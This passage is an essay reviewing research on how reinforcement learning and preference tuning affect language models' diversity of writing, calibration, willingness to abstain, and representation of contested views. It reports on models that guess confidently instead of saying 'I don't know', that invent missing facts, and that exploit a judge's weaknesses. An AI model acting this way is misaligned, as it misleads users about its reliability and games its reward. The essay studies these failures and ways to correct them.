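The most important choice in an essay or story may be made before the writing starts. In *DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model plans the audience, content, structure, style and presentation before it reasons and writes. During training, the model drafts several continuations at each planning step, and the method keeps the ones that differ most. A preference model scores the finished texts, and those above a quality threshold earn a bonus for word sequences that no other text in the group contains.

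The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on WritingBench, a broad writing test. The last three rows show alternative training methods applied after the same kind of fine-tuning, including Cao and colleagues' own run of Darling.

| Model | Quality | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.74 | 15.84 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 6.04 | 10.99 |
| Then GRPO | 6.32 | 9.07 |
| Then Darling | 6.23 | 8.82 |
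| Then DPWriter | 6.43 | 10.45 |

DPWriter prevented most of the further loss of diversity caused by GRPO and produced slightly better texts. It didn't restore the diversity that fine-tuning had removed, although some of that diversity was probably rambling by the base model. Most of DPWriter's gain came from the bonus. Diversity fell to 9.19 without the bonus, compared with 10.05 with the bonus but without the branching plans.

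In tests by Cao and colleagues, Darling did no better than GRPO, and with a small Llama model it did clearly worse on both measures. They were testing a rival method and used smaller models and different training data, so this isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that Darling's success depends on the set-up.

RLMR, which Liao and colleagues developed at Tencent, deals with quality and not variety. One model scores the writing and another checks whether it obeys the request, for example by staying under a word limit. A simple average of the two scores might still reward a beautiful text that breaks the rules. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty δ from every rule-breaking text, large enough to leave it below the group's average:

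δ = (n × r + n × γ − total of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts, k is the number that break a rule, r is the highest score among those k texts, and γ is how far below the average score that highest-scoring text must end up. Suppose three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. Then δ is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, and the second text's score drops to 4, one point below the new average of 5. Training then favours only the first text.

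For comparison, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on the rule checks alone, and its WritingBench score fell from 6.14 to 5.73. Training on the writing score alone raised it to 7.05, but the model's texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and it followed fewer instructions. RLMR raised the score to 7.93 and also improved instruction following. Checkable rules can therefore make writing worse when they are the only reward, but the damage isn't inevitable. These results don't show whether RLMR's texts resemble each other.

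### Erased or hidden variety

If a different prompt can bring back lost variety, training can't have erased it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one answer at a time. A user can also ask only for answers below a given probability, such as 10%.

The method comes with an explanation of why preference tuning narrows a model. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more familiar text more helpful, as measured by its probability under a base model. If the reward includes a bonus of α × log π₀(y) for familiarity, the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

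π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a three-to-one preference between two equally good answers becomes nine to one. A program that checks a final number adds no such bonus, so the bonus explains narrowing from preference tuning but not from verifiable rewards.

For poems, stories and jokes, the new prompt produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking directly. In one example, the model had to continue the words "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

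The most useful test measured the diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at different stages of post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. With a direct request, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With a Verbalized Sampling prompt, it stayed at around 30% after each stage, including RLVR. The model can therefore still produce much of the variety that DPO seems to remove. The remaining gap of about 15 points below the base model could be variety that training erased, variety that this prompt doesn't elicit, or incoherence in the base model's poems.

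Another possible explanation for the recovery is that a model writing five poems in one reply can avoid repeating the earlier ones, so the list may be varied even if the model's original range is gone. This seems to account for much of the effect with jokes, where human ratings of diversity on a scale from 1 to 4 rose from 1.83 for direct requests to 2.93 for a plain list of five, and only to 3.01 with probabilities added. For poems and stories, a plain list helped much less, and adding probabilities helped more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for many answers at once, or worse. When GPT-4o had to give 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the valid answers and the version with probabilities covered 87%.

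Variety can also be "hidden" in different ways. In Zhou and Li's number puzzles, a small model could finish solutions that it no longer started, but asking it for a different method had little effect. Larger models gained more from Verbalized Sampling, perhaps because they are better at following an unusual request. Variety that appears only with a special prompt does little for most users, because a person who asks for one story still gets the usual one.

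### Story openings and emotional arcs

Nearly all these methods use standard diversity scores to judge success, and some reward the model directly for raising a similar score. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, challenges that approach. It finds that stories became more uniform in their emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and type of opening, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

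A general diversity score can easily miss a pattern that stories share. A story about a widowed beekeeper and one about a stranded astronaut might both open with a description of the light, sink into grief and end in quiet hope. Because they share few words and have different subjects, an embedding would place them far apart and Darling's classifier would probably count them as different. A reader of twenty such stories would notice the pattern. Measures of the same texts also disagree in other ways. Olmo's finished models still told distinct stories by the logical measure of Karouzos and colleagues, although their embeddings had converged.

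The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies implicit preferences in the reward. If the scoring model gives hopeful endings slightly higher scores, adding a bonus for different plots doesn't remove that preference, and the model being trained can earn both rewards by varying the plot and keeping the ending hopeful. This problem comes from preference rewards, and the paper doesn't trace it to rewards for correct mathematics or code. It still weakens the claim that the remedies have solved the loss of diversity in fiction. CreativeInstruct goes further than most by comparing the structure of events in stories, but stories with different events can still have the same mood.

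### Rubrics for writing

Developers who want to train writing directly often use rubric rewards. A rubric can reward things no program can check, such as a believable character, and developers can see and change what it rewards. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, also from ICML 2026, has the judge compare texts in pairs and adds new criteria as training goes on. The changing criteria make it harder for the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Other methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred steps, while this method kept improving beyond 1,000 and preserved the model's entropy. The trained model's stories won 70.5% of comparisons with the starting model's.

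Rubric rewards can clearly improve judges' ratings of writing, but in theory they are more likely than pass/fail rewards to reduce its variety. A pass/fail reward gives every correct proof a 1 whatever its method, while a rubric can give one good story 0.8 and another 0.7. At the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, that difference multiplies the first story's probability relative to the second's by about seven. If the criteria favour concrete detail and restraint, every story will drift towards those qualities, including stories that would have been better as farce. Banning clichés may only replace them with new ones, because a phrase that raises the judge's score in one story will also raise it in the next thousand.

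A model can preserve entropy by varying its wording and still tell the same kind of story. Changing the grading criteria during training should help, provided the later criteria don't all reward the same taste. Using different rubrics for different requests might help more, because there is little reason to judge a eulogy and a comic sketch by the same standard. The judge would also need to compare stories written for many unrelated prompts, or it couldn't penalize a model for ending most of them the same way.

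## Calibration and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Under a pass/fail reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model with a 5% chance of guessing right does better on average by guessing. The model might therefore learn to give a definite answer where a careful adviser would express doubt or ask for more information. This could damage its judgment without affecting its diversity scores.

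### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is rewarded only for correct answers, and in eight attempts at a question it says "I don't know" four times and guesses four times, once correctly. Under the original GRPO formula, the correct guess has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts have −0.38 each, whether they are wrong guesses or abstentions. If all four guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero and nothing discourages guessing. An abstention's advantage can never be positive, so this reward can't directly reinforce abstaining.

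In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when they don't know an answer partly because benchmarks rarely reward abstention. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Such errors begin with the base model, which can't work out a birthday it has never seen from patterns in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". RLVR uses the same kind of marking to reward models during training.

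They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, so an answer that is right 60% of the time loses 0.6 points on average and the model does better to abstain.

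*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's scores imply that this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions. It also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The safeguard can't catch a misconception that appears in both answers, a weakness it shares with majority voting.

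Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more often, but not often enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

These results show that models guess too much, but not whether reasoning training makes this worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. An abstention could be "I don't know", a request for details or an answer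 with suitable caveats. A small language model identified the abstentions and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when abstaining was correct, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the problem. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

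Both reasoning models learned by imitating stronger models' written reasoning, so the 24% drop is weak evidence about the effect of the reward itself. A stage-by-stage test of Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. RLVR training on mathematics and checkable instructions then reduced abstention. The pattern was similar in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

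Newer open models still have the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning models than in their chat counterparts. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison study, but the people had an easier task because they first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

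There is less evidence about the largest commercial systems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports poor calibration and limited abstention in leading models that handle both images and text. It also reports a trade-off between accuracy and abstention.

Reinforcement learning can also increase abstention if the reward changes. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO to train four small reasoning models, rewarding the right outcome and penalizing any reasoning that continued after the model had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the models could still answer the other questions, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026)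 describes a related method that tells the model how much credit it will get for "I don't know", from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that credit.

### When a model has to state its confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They asked reasoning models and ordinary chat models questions from six datasets and had them rate their confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

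On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a version of Qwen2.5-32B taught to reason by DeepSeek R1 had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary chat version. The two were about equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The count of 33 may be slightly wrong, because the paper's tables list identical scores for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every dataset.

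The improvement came mainly from considering alternatives and backtracking. When Yoon and colleagues cut the passages where the Qwen model did this and asked for its confidence again, the calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Cutting only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the error to 0.063. Ordinary chat models also improved when given three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training.

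The findings on abstention and confidence can both be true because the tests measure different things. Yoon and colleagues required models to state their confidence on questions that had answers. AbstentionBench tested whether models would express doubt, without being asked to, on questions that had no answer. A model that answered every question, gave its guesses 30% confidence and got 30% of them right would be perfectly calibrated but would never abstain.

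Reasoning models often do detect that a question can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Users can ask for a confidence level or say that abstaining is acceptable. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both chat and reasoning models.

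The studies also compare different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly measured the benefit of thinking at length before answering, while a reward for correctness can change how confident a model is before it thinks at all. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with the model's thinking mode off. The model solved more AIME problems after training, but its average confidence on them rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration got worse. Long reasoning may therefore offset some of the overconfidence that the reward causes.

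### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is known as the Brier score, a standard way to judge weather forecasts and other predictions.

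The table works through an answer that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | RLCR reward if right | RLCR reward if wrong | Average RLCR reward | Average plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The plain reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to report its own reliability accurately. Under RLCR, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success.

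If that chance is p, an accurate confidence earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under a reward based on calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other standard scoring rules can also favor deliberate mistakes, even when combined with the correctness reward. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

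RLCR doesn't stop a model from guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 5% still earns a slightly positive reward on average, but the user can see from the stated confidence that it is a guess.

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model with each reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often be uncertain. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA, and their averages across six datasets that the training didn't cover.

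| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Plain reward (RLVR) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, RLVR worsened calibration relative to the base model, while RLCR roughly halved the error.

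The RLVR figures are consistent with a model that always claims to be certain. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere. The RLVR model's confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. RLVR therefore lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because the model got more questions right.

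The base model's overconfidence is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' observation that base models are often well calibrated, because the two findings concern different measures of confidence. Kalai and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose base version assigned accurate probabilities to multiple-choice options. Those probabilities, which come directly from the model's output layer, became less accurate after reinforcement learning. A confidence level that the model writes out is separate text, and a base model's training has done little to make it accurate.

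Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLVR reached 72.9% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.26, and RLCR reached 72.7% with an error of 0.10. On five datasets outside mathematics, RLCR cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than RLVR's.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the change in reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence level. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instructions, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

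How much calibration training lowers accuracy may depend on the setting. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B. RLCR also leaves substantial calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Even so, the results show that rewarding correct answers doesn't have to make a model overconfident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that plain RLVR doesn't target calibration.

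### Several answers with probabilities

A user who sees a single answer with 40% confidence knows to be careful but doesn't learn what the alternatives are. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give three different answers in one response. In the basic version, the model earns a point for each answer that matches an accepted one. In a second version, the model also gives a confidence level with each answer, and the average squared error of those levels is subtracted from its reward, as in RLCR. One response to a patient's symptoms listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30.

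They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks. The first was medical diagnosis, where the answer key lists several plausible conditions. The second was HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, where one answer is right but the evidence may not reveal it. The third was short programs, which a programmer can write in more than one way. The table compares the basic version with a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. The last column gives the accuracy of the first answer on the list, or of one randomly chosen sample.

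| Task and training | Correct answers per set | Share of answers that differ | Tokens per set | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.62 | 62% | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.79 | 100% | 677 | 42% |
| HotpotQA, one answer | 0.17 | 59% | 1,466 | 19% |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 100% | 544 | 19% |
| Programs, one answer | 0.98 | 70% | 512 | 29% |
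| Programs, three answers | 1.35 | 99% | 235 | 49% |

Models trained to give three answers found more correct ones on every task and used about half as many tokens or fewer. Part of the difference in variety comes from a separate reward that required the three answers to be distinct. A fairer test on diagnosis compared 30 single answers with ten sets of three, where one set could repeat answers from another. The sets contained about eight different diagnoses per patient and the single answers about four, and more of the diagnoses in the sets were correct.

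In diagnosis, the gain came with a less accurate first answer, which was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to give only one answer. The list would help a doctor who considers all of it, but a patient who reads only the first answer would be better off with the single-answer model.

The results for programs are less convincing than they look. When Puri and colleagues asked for three programs, the first was correct 35% of the time for the model trained on single answers and 34% for the untrained model. The single-answer training had achieved very little, so it is a weak baseline. The measure of variety can also overstate differences, because it counts two programs as different if their code has a different structure. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three "different" programs use the same method and differ only in how they store the intermediate steps.

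Adding the confidence reward worked very well for diagnosis, where the calibration error of the first answer fell from 0.16 to 0.01. On HotpotQA it fell only from 0.38 to 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. Even after training, the model's three confidence levels still tended to add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

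These experiments suggest that a checkable reward can teach a model to present alternatives if the answer key contains several answers or the reward gives credit for a list, but requests for advice rarely have such an answer key.

### Questions that no fact settles

All these methods need a reference answer to check against. In the RLCR formula, c is 1 or 0 because such an answer exists. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, there is no reference answer, so c has no value and the squared error can't be calculated. A model could still output 70% confidence that the person should leave, but nobody could check whether about 70 of 100 such judgments were right.

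Calibration still applies to the facts the decision depends on. The model might estimate the chance that the new employer will survive for three years, or that someone with the person's experience could find similar work if it failed. It could even predict whether the person will be glad of the decision a year later, since the person can report that. How people would divide on the question is also a fact the model could predict, but predicting the majority's view correctly doesn't make that view right for the person asking.

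These estimates don't determine how much security is worth giving up for more interesting work. Two people could accept every probability and still choose differently without either making a mistake. An overall confidence level would hide this because it would combine factual uncertainty, which more information can reduce, with a difference in priorities that may remain.

Sometimes a model lacks a fact about the person asking. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "hidden context", such as whether a question about phones refers to mobiles or landlines. Advice often depends on such context, including the person's savings, dependants and health. The model should often ask for this information, and a reward could encourage asking if the training included conversations in which the extra information changed the answer.

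AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) includes subjective questions and counts a response as correct if it avoids a definite answer. This is a reasonable test for unwarranted certainty, but a vague "it depends" passes as easily as a response that explains what the choice depends on, so a model trained to pass it could learn to be evasive. Replacing the answer key with a judging model would make the RLCR formula usable again, but the stated confidence would then predict the judge's approval, and a model could be perfectly calibrated yet still give poor advice whenever the judge favored poor answers.

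## Advice, contested values and the case for and against narrower answers

Suppose people split 60/40 on whether someone should give up a job abroad to care for an ageing parent, with 60% saying yes. To train a model on this question with a correctness reward, a developer needs an answer key. One way to get it is to draw a person at random each time and mark the model right if it agrees with that person. A model that always says yes is then right 60% of the time. A model that matches the split, saying yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, is right less often:

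0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the model says yes with probability q, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. Even with a 51/49 split, the model would maximize its expected reward by giving the majority view every time.

On a contested question, the majority view earns more reward on average, so maximising reward means dropping the minority view, whereas two correct proofs earn the same reward. A KL penalty softens this effect, depending on its weight, β. If the starting model matches the 60/40 split, the optimal policy answers yes 77% of the time at β = 0.25, but the minority answer practically vanishes at β = 0.001.

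The developer could avoid this by asking the model what share of people would say yes and reducing its reward in proportion to the squared error of its answer, as in the rewards for stated confidence. The model's best answer is then 60%.

This calculation shows what would happen if developers graded opinions the way they grade math answers. It doesn't show that RLVR makes a model side with majorities, because training on mathematics and code alone involves no opinion questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model picks up a similar habit from mathematics.

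### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three reasonable ways a model could respond to the 60/40 split.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, meaning those supported by some inconclusive evidence or held by large parts of the population. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. On the question about the parent, every reply would set out the case for going and the case for staying. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, such as a religious tradition that stresses duty to parents. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so 60% of its replies would be yes.

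All three approaches have drawbacks. Presenting every view can create false balance if the model treats a fringe opinion as reasonable. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and steering by a broad label can produce a stereotype. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match. Sorensen and colleagues add that random variation is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asks for advice once would get a single view picked by chance.

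Overton and distributional pluralism can also conflict. Most diversity measures are closer to the distributional kind, so a model that covers both sides in every reply would score low on them. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model's advice is one-sided.

Models that predate RLVR matched a population's opinions less closely after post-training. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical. For respondents in the United States, the distance rose after post-training from 0.36 to 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also rose for nearly all the other models they tested.

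### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of diversity is a change of form. A base model spreads different views over many short replies, and a chat model gathers them into one longer reply.

They tested this with the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests. On the controversial questions, the chat model's replies were about eleven times as long as the base model's and twice as similar to one another. Most of the base model's replies said yes or no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides. GPT-4 then compared individual base replies with the chat reply to the same request, and usually rated a base reply unhelpful when it contained something the chat reply left out.

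This is a good objection to treating every fall in diversity as a loss. It may also explain part of the fall that Karouzos and colleagues measured on the PRISM questions about values, which the finished models answered at length. But the study covers small models from before RLVR, and it relies on GPT-4 to rate helpfulness. GPT-4 might underrate the same unusual advice that a chat model leaves out.

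An answer that covers both sides can also say very little about each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people actually hold or find defensible. If people hold four views and a model lists three of them, plus two that nobody holds or finds defensible, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Without the validity measure, a model could look more pluralistic by making up opinions.

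*Argument Collapse* (2026) measured something close to coverage in public debates. With ordinary prompts, 56.1% of the models' responses supported the proposition under debate. Prompts designed to produce variety brought this down to 49.6%, almost exactly the human writers' 49.7%. Yet with these prompts a typical model produced only about half of the main arguments people had made. Five models together covered 73.9%. They produced 98.1% of the arguments made by several writers, but only 67.8% of those made by only one. Some of those one-off arguments were probably eccentric, but others may have been the most original in the debate.

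### Different words for the same view

Varied wording doesn't guarantee varied viewpoints. "You'll regret the years you missed" and "No salary buys back time with your mother" share almost no words, but they give the same reason for the same decision. Even when the reward determines which recommendation a model gives, the model can still phrase it in many ways.

*More Is Not More* (2026) therefore told its human judges to call one set of answers broader only if it contained different positions, reasons, concerns, consequences or recommendations. Differences in length, style or examples did not count. By this standard, adding demographic details to the description of a character the model was playing did not reliably broaden the opinions it gave. Similarly, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that in long simulations the models' vocabulary kept growing while the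 diversity of meaning levelled off.

The same narrowing also appears in people's writing. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares 372,793 personal statements submitted to four American universities before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words but contained less varied ideas, and their themes were less distinctive. Applicants and their schools may have changed in other ways over those years, but a controlled experiment produced the same pattern.

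### Whether reasoning models recognize disagreement

A model that gives one recommendation can still be able to predict that people will disagree about it. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using online posts and chatbot answers that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or helpfulness. The models predicted what share of the labellers had said yes. Each of the 50 comparisons was between a reasoning model from the DeepSeek R1 series and a chat model built from the same base model.

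On the most disputed items, where at least a third of the labellers disagreed with the majority, the R1 models made the better prediction in only 18% of comparisons. Yet asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning is not harmful in itself. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares on these items (lower is better), calculated from the paper's results for the five datasets.

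| Prompt | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | R1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Five examples | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

These averages reflect less badly on the R1 models than the 18% figure does. Without examples, the R1 models did slightly better than chat models that answered immediately. None of the models did well. Every item had a split between 50/50 and 67/33, so a model that always answered "50%" would have been off by at most 0.17. On a random sample of items, many of which caused little disagreement, the R1 models came closer to the true share in 62% of comparisons. Their weakness seems limited to questions that divide people.

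Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the labelling guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while V3 considered people's different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that R1 may have learned this approach from training on mathematics and code, where answers are definite. That is plausible, but four of the five sizes of "RLVR" model were trained only to imitate R1's answers, and even the full R1 differs from V3 in more than the reward. The result is a reason to test the reward's effect, but it doesn't yet show that the reward is responsible.

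Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately is compatible with this one. If 60% of people choose a label, a model can be completely confident that the majority chose it and be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't reflect that the other 40% chose differently.

The models also described disagreement better than they reproduced it. In 98% of comparisons on disputed items, asking a model what share of people would say yes worked better than asking it the question ten times and counting its answers. This may explain why step-by-step reasoning helped here but hurt in *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). That study had models play individual shoppers in a 2010 Korean experiment on buying instant noodles, then compared the spread of their choices with that of people's. The more a prompt made the models reason, the less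 their choices resembled the human distribution. Even the best model's answers on how many packs to buy were more than twice as far from people's as those of a simple baseline that ignored the promotion on offer.

Noodles are a matter of taste, not values, and other evidence on values suggests the opposite. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 matched people's survey answers better than any other model tested, and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to DeepSeek-V3. If training for reasoning generally destroyed a model's ability to reflect how opinions are distributed, R1 should have done clearly worse than V3.

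### Clinical and moral dilemmas

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas with no single right answer, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Two physicians checked every case. Twenty-five American physicians then chose between two recommendations for each case, and 12 leading models answered each case ten times.

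The physicians' median disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The models' explanations were broader than their recommendations, mentioning on average 86% of the relevant values on the two sides, such as patient autonomy and the duty to prevent harm. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the explanations came fairly close to Overton pluralism, but the recommendations did not match the distribution of physicians' views.

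But this compares one model answering ten times with 25 different people. Each physician answered only once, and would probably also repeat the same advice if shown the same case ten times. A fairer comparison is between different models and different physicians. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to four values, and found that the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The advice a patient receives could therefore depend heavily on which model the hospital bought.

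Thinking for longer doesn't seem to change moral verdicts much. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five leading models 100 moral scenarios with thinking mode on and off. Agreement between the models was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This is weak evidence of convergence, because Madur picked those scenarios for their disagreement, and some of it would probably have disappeared in any second test. The experiment also compares two settings of each trained model, so it can't show the effect of reasoning training itself.

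The style of moral argument may be more uniform than the verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning, and average scores for six very different dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. People, by contrast, tend to reason at different stages depending on the dilemma. The paper concludes that models apply a fixed rhetorical style whatever the problem. That may be right, but two arguments at the same stage can still raise different considerations.

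### Rewards for answers to contested questions

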